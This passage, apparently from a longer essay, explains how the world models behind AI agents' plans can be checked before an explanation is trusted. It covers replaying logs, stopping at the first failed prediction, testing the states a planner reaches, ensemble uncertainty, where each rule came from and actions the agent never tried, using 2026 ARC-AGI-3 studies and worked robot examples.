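| Missing obstacle | The wall on the cart's track | Nothing | A false claim about where the plan leads |
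| Missing opportunity | The building's service hatch | Nothing | Nothing |

The omitted tiebreak in the chess-like game belongs in both of the last two rows, because it hurts a player who is behind on material and helps one who is ahead. A reader could notice the omission only if an explanation mentioned a draw at the move limit.

The price formula was also missing a rule. It had no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so people couldn't find the problem by studying the numbers it did contain. A note about the unusual apartments helped because it directed people to the apartments instead of the formula. The coffee study's pictures helped in a similar way, by showing what the agent expected beside what was there.

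This limits how much a more detailed explanation can help. Printing more of the program gives the reader more chances to spot a wrong rule. But it adds nothing about a missing rule, and may make it harder to notice the claim that would have revealed the omission.

### An untested case

None of these studies tested readers on explanations of plans known to exploit a model error. Lam and colleagues found errors in the search trees of lost games, but didn't establish that those errors had led the agent to choose its moves. The coffee-making agents failed because researchers had changed the kitchen, not because a search had exploited a model error.

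Readers might find exploited errors more easily than the errors in these studies, because an exploited error is part of the main reason given for the plan. They might also do worse, because the plan has an excellent predicted return and the caretaker reads about it before anything has gone wrong. The developers and the coffee-study participants, by contrast, knew that the agent had failed.

The cart would make a good test. Researchers could show people the track, give them explanations from planners with and without the wall in their models, and ask before each run whether the plan will work. They would need to count both the bad plans people catch and the sound plans they wrongly reject. They would also need a group that sees only the plan, because people may not need an explanation to spot a bad one, as when a caretaker hears that the robot is heading for a door the caretaker knows is locked.

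## What must be added to an explanation before it can be believed about the world?

A caretaker who carries the key to a door can correct the robot by herself. Most people who read an agent's explanation know less about its environment, so they need evidence that the rules behind the plan are true. Several kinds of evidence can help show that the model matches the environment. Each supports only some claims, so readers need to know which claims a check could have refuted.

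### Replaying the record

Replay verification runs the recorded actions through the model and compares its predictions with what the agent observed. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, measured how much this helps on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which an agent must work out, without instructions, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time, whose performance is scored as 100.

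Rodionov built four agents on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All four could write and run code.

1. The text agent keeps a written description of the game's rules.
2. The program agent also maintains a world model and a planner as code.
3. The simplifying agent does the same, but regularly receives prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
4. The verifying agent also gets a fixed format for its program and software that replays every recorded attempt.

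The replay software sets up the starting state of each attempt, runs the recorded actions in the program and compares each predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell on a 64 by 64 grid. It also checks that the program ends a level when the game did. The agent is instructed to run this software after every change to the model, but nothing forces it to.

Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two OpenAI models, at two levels of reasoning effort.

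| Language model and effort | Text | Program | Simplifying | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The verifying agent came first in every row, sometimes narrowly, but a better language model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the checks. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text agent, weighted by price. Rodionov warns that its lead may not come from replay alone, because it also received templates and helper programs. Each agent played each game only once, so luck could also have affected the scores. On one game, the verifying agent scored 86 with GPT-5.5 at high effort and 5 at extra high.

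In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the verifying agent finished all 183 levels at both effort settings, with scores of about 99 and fewer than half the actions of the human baseline. The text agent, which has no required program or replay check, also finished every level at the highest setting, with a score of 96 and 41% fewer actions than the baseline. Both agents have therefore saturated the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games were public, and its training data may have included them, so Rodionov draws no conclusion about unseen games.

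These scores measure how well the agents play, not whether their explanations are true. A program has an advantage as an explanation because software can replay it and compare the result with what happened. If the replay fails, the program is wrong about at least one thing that happened, and the software can identify the step. The text agent may be right that red blocks push blue ones, but software can't check a sentence this way.

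A pass is much weaker evidence because, as Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchWorld*, many programs can reproduce the same log, from a table that memorises every recorded step to a compact set of rules. They have a language model write programs for text-based environments, such as simulated kitchens and online shops, and they accept a repair only if it improves replay on recordings that weren't used for the first draft. This check catches a memorised table, but it can't catch a missing rule that neither set of recordings involves, such as the tiebreak that 40 random games often missed.

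Bai and colleagues also found that a model that matches the record more closely can be worse for choosing actions. When their programs had an extra memory for recurring text, they predicted the next description more accurately but were less useful to an agent deciding what to do. Much of the text stays the same whatever the agent does, so a program can get most of a description right and still be wrong about the difference between two actions, which is what a contrastive explanation makes a claim about.

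### Stopping at the first surprise

Software can make the same comparison while a plan is running, and the verifying agent's workspace contained a utility that does this. Given a list of planned actions, it predicts the result of the next one, executes that action, and cancels the rest of the plan if the actual result differs from the prediction. The agent's instructions didn't mention the utility, though the agent was free to find and use it. Rodionov's scores don't show how useful it is.

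In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such a stop a standard part of their agent, which also writes programs for unfamiliar games and checks them against its full history. They removed one component at a time and tested each version with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that took people the most actions. The complete agent scored 72.9, compared with 62.3 without the history checks and 52.4 without the stop.

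In one of these games, the agent without the stop assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. It made 42 more moves after its first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of the actions by the agent without the stop came after a failed prediction in the same plan.

A stop like this would have helped the cart that kept driving into a wall, because its planner never compared the measured position with its previous prediction. One comparison would have shown that the cart was at 8.0 when the model had put it further along the track. The stop is less useful for the robot in the corridor, because nothing contradicts its model's predictions until it falls. Before relying on a stop, someone has to decide whether the damage from the agent's first mistake would be acceptable.

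Steps that go as predicted are evidence too, and they are more relevant than most logged steps because they belong to a plan the agent chose. Zeng and colleagues also ran their agent in MazeBench, a puzzle world of 256 rooms. After about 2,600 actions, it learned that a player on ice slides until something stops them. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it used the rule to plan a 38-move route through an ice maze in a different room, and every move went as predicted. The claim "The player will slide as far as the next wall" would have been well supported in that room because the rule had already worked elsewhere.

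### Testing where the planner goes

People can also test the world model in the states a planner will reach before they let the planner act. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* demonstrates this with Beacon, the guessing game in which the faulty program is wrong only in the final round. A test of 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of never reaching that round.

Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner that used the true rules. Competent players always survive to the final round, so the test now included that round.

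| Test of the faulty program | Errors found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 0 in 8,156 checks | Accept |
| 1,999 random games and one by the trusted planner | 4 in 8,190 checks | Reject |
| Search of the true game, deepest positions first | 2 in 34 checks | Reject |

The program was still right in 99.95% of the checks in the second row. It would have passed an acceptance test that required 99.9% accuracy, although it loses every game.

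The trusted planner must not use the program under test, because errors in that program could keep the planner away from the states that would reveal them. The pendulum's invented second stop could have this effect.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* also gives a formula for what a pass guarantees. Suppose the program is final before anyone draws the test games, it passes all N of them, and the test notices every error that a game reaches. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability that another game of the same kind will reach an error is at most

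ln(20) / N, or about 3/N.

For 2,000 random games, the limit is 0.15%. If each of N test games has a probability λ of coming from the trusted planner, the limit for that planner's games is about 3/(λN). This is 0.3% if half of the 2,000 games come from the trusted planner. If an average of one does, the limit is 300%, which guarantees nothing. One game was enough in Beacon because every competent game passes through the faulty round.

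This kind of test takes more work than replaying a log. It needs a competent player and the correct answers, and its guarantee covers only the positions that player reaches. The search in the third row needs no trusted planner, but Beacon makes it unusually easy because every unsafe move ends the game. In most games, the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth.

No program contains a building's true rules, so the closest substitutes are supervised trial runs and the logs of skilled drivers. An explanation could include the fact that the model made no errors on, say, 1,000 trips by experienced drivers, which is more informative than an accuracy score from random driving.

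### Reporting where the data run out

Sometimes nobody can run more trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings and don't interact with the environment until training is over. One of the central challenges is *distributional shift*, in which the finished agent behaves differently from whoever made the recordings and so ends up in situations the recordings don't cover.

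A common response is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. MOReL, a method that Rahul Kidambi, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2020, builds the warning into the world model. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the ensemble's predictions of the next state, MOReL computes

disagreement(s, a) = the largest distance between any fᵢ(s, a) and fⱼ(s, a).

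If the disagreement is above a threshold, MOReL's model moves the agent to an artificial final state with a penalty. Otherwise it uses the learned prediction. Plans that pass through unfamiliar states score badly, so the agent avoids them.

Suppose the corridor robot has rarely run from cell 2, and four models predict that it will end up in cells 4, 4, 3 and 2 if it runs. These predictions differ by up to two cells. If the threshold is one cell and the penalty is 10 points, the predicted return for running drops from 7 to −12, so the robot walks and earns 4. On a dry floor, though, it would give up 3 points on every trip and never collect the data that could show this.

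Pessimism also makes explanations harder to interpret. "Running would have returned −12" is faithful to the model, but most people would think the robot expected an accident, when the −12 is mostly a penalty for uncertainty. A better explanation is, "The robot walked because its models' predictions for a run from cell 2 differ by two cells, and its log contains only three such runs."

Models that agree can all be wrong, especially if they learned from the same data. None of the 120 programs in Aguilar Martín's largest trial included the tiebreak, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Software could instead count how many recorded transitions resemble each step of a plan and flag any step with too few. But it can judge resemblance only by the variables it has. If the robot has run into cell 4 on 300 dry days and there is no variable for water, the software will count all 300 as similar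 to running into it on a wet day.

Uncertainty about a step matters only if it could change the choice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, therefore compare the possible error with the advantage at stake. Their agent follows a suggestion from its world model only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the estimated advantage over a known fallback, B is a limit on the model's error in that comparison, and ξ is a limit on the error in estimating S, for example because of too few simulations. In the locked-door case, the door's predicted advantage is 4 steps. If such comparisons can be wrong by up to 5 steps, the robot should go round the courtyard, or somebody should try the door first.

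Zhu and colleagues tested the margin rule on three sets of tasks in which a language model has to call software tools correctly. An agent using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63% of the time on average by itself. When it accepted every revision from a world model, its success rate fell to 51%. With the margin rule, its success rate was 92%, compared with 76% for a rule they label pessimistic. All the rules judged the same proposed revisions, so the gain came from deciding which ones to accept.

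Setting B requires past comparisons with known answers, and the guarantee assumes that new comparisons resemble them. The guarantee also limits harmful acceptances as a share of all suggestions, not of the accepted ones. If the limit is 5% and the agent accepts one suggestion in ten, up to half of the accepted suggestions could be harmful. This matters for planners because they tend to propose the plans that the model overrates.

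### Where each rule came from

When a language model writes the program, a rule can come from the specification, from the recorded observations or from the language model's general knowledge, often called its *prior*. A reader needs to check different things in each case.

| Origin | Example | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manual states that the door locks at six | The manual is wrong or out of date |
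| Observations | The door opened on all 500 recorded pushes | Every push was in the daytime |
| Prior | A key on a hook by a door probably opens it | This key belongs to a cupboard |

Aguilar Martín proves that if a rule never comes up in the recorded games, no learner can recover it from those games alone, so it must come from the specification or the prior. In his tic-tac-toe experiment with a hidden centre square, GPT-5.4 could take the ordinary rules from its prior, but not which square was hidden. Once the written rules named the square, its program passed every check of what players could see.

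A rule's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. WorldCoder's guess about the key, for example, would gain support once the door opened. Bai and colleagues deliberately rely on the language model's prior to favour compact, reusable rules over memorised ones. If a rule is labelled as a guess, the reader knows that it needs checking.

The label needs a reliable source. Rodionov instructed all four agents to keep a file that states what the model predicts, why the agent believes it and which observations it can't explain. This file is useful, but the agent writes it, and a language model can invent a reason for a rule as easily as for a move. A mechanical test is to remove the rule and replay the log. If every prediction still matches, the log doesn't support the rule. For example, removing the opening hours from the rule for the office door changes no prediction about 500 daytime pushes.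 The test takes one replay per rule. It can mislead when either of two rules is enough for the same prediction, because removing only one changes nothing. The low income and the large debts, for instance, were each enough for the bank to refuse a loan.

### The actions nobody took

A log can match the model perfectly but contain nothing about the actions the agent rejected. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can make it impossible to tell from the log why an agent does badly.

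Their proof uses a small decision problem, retold here with doors. A robot can try one of three doors each day, and getting through earns 10 points. Its world model predicts that all three are locked. Its planner considers only doors A and B, and picks A if they tie. Door A really is locked, so the robot fails every day, as the model predicted. Door C is unlocked, so the robot could have earned 10 points a day by trying it.

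The robot's log is the same whether door B opens or is locked, but the cause of the loss differs. If B opens, a correct model would have sent the robot through it, so the model caused the whole loss. If B is locked, the planner caused the whole loss, because it never considers C and correcting the model would change nothing.

Door B could also open only some of the time. If it opens with probability p, the model is responsible for 10p points of the loss and the planner for 10(1 − p). In the worst case, any method of estimating this split from the log will be off by at least 5 points on average. The model's predictions are correct for everything the robot actually does. More days of the same behaviour don't help, nor does reading the model's and planner's code.

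Before the explanation can be believed about the world, it needs evidence from trying door B, the untried action. In a simulated version of the problem, Zhu and colleagues' attributions were right 50.25% of the time from the log alone, no better than a coin toss, and 100% of the time with evidence about the untried action. When outcomes involve chance, one trial may not be enough. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the action's advantage, so confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as many trials.

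A contrastive explanation includes a claim about the option the planner rejected, such as a door the robot never tries. That claim needs the same kind of deliberate trial.

A formal proof about a plan inherits the model's errors too. Software can prove that a plan never brings a robot within a metre of a person, but the proof covers only the people and movements in the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems around such proofs. Each system would have a world model, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. Because the model may be false, the paper proposes that it should represent its own uncertainty and be open to inspection by experts. The verifier could then prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of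 just certifying the system as safe. This helps if the possibilities in the model include something close to the truth, but they won't include a wet floor that nobody thought of. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't present a finished system. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on the idea in 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI.

### An annotated explanation

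Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a 180 kg pallet to the packing station. It can drive 60 metres over a ramp, or 45 metres along a flat route with a roller shutter in the way. A language model wrote its world model. The robot heads for the ramp, and a supervisor asks why. Its software could print this:

> The planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time. It predicted 40 seconds over the ramp and 55 seconds on the flat route through the shutter, with 30 seconds of driving and 25 seconds of waiting for the shutter to open. The rule that the robot drives at 1.5 metres a second, including on the ramp, comes from observations. It is supported by 2,140 trips in this warehouse, 310 of them over the ramp. The last 200 trips took place after the program was final, and all matched to within a second. The rule that the ramp is safe for loads of up to 250 kg comes from the supplier's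 data sheet. The robot has crossed the ramp 310 times without an accident, but never with more than 120 kg. The shutter's opening time comes from the language model's prior and has no supporting evidence from this warehouse, because the planner has chosen the ramp every time. If the shutter opens in less than 10 seconds, the flat route is quicker. The program has no variables for spills, people or other vehicles. The robot will stop if it is more than 20 cm from its predicted position.

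The supervisor can check the first paragraph by rerunning the search and the rest by looking in the warehouse. The 310 safe crossings are evidence only for loads of up to 120 kg. For heavier loads, the claim that the ramp is safe depends on the data sheet, which describes the ramp as it left the factory. The automatic stop doesn't guarantee safety, because stopping halfway up a slope with 180 kg may be no safer than carrying on.

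The shutter time is a guess, and the choice of route depends on it. The supervisor can correct it with a stopwatch, whereas even years of on-time deliveries over the ramp would not. If the shutter opens in 8 seconds, the flat route takes 38 seconds, and the planner will choose that route once she changes the number in the program. Nobody will then need to find out today whether the ramp can take the pallet.
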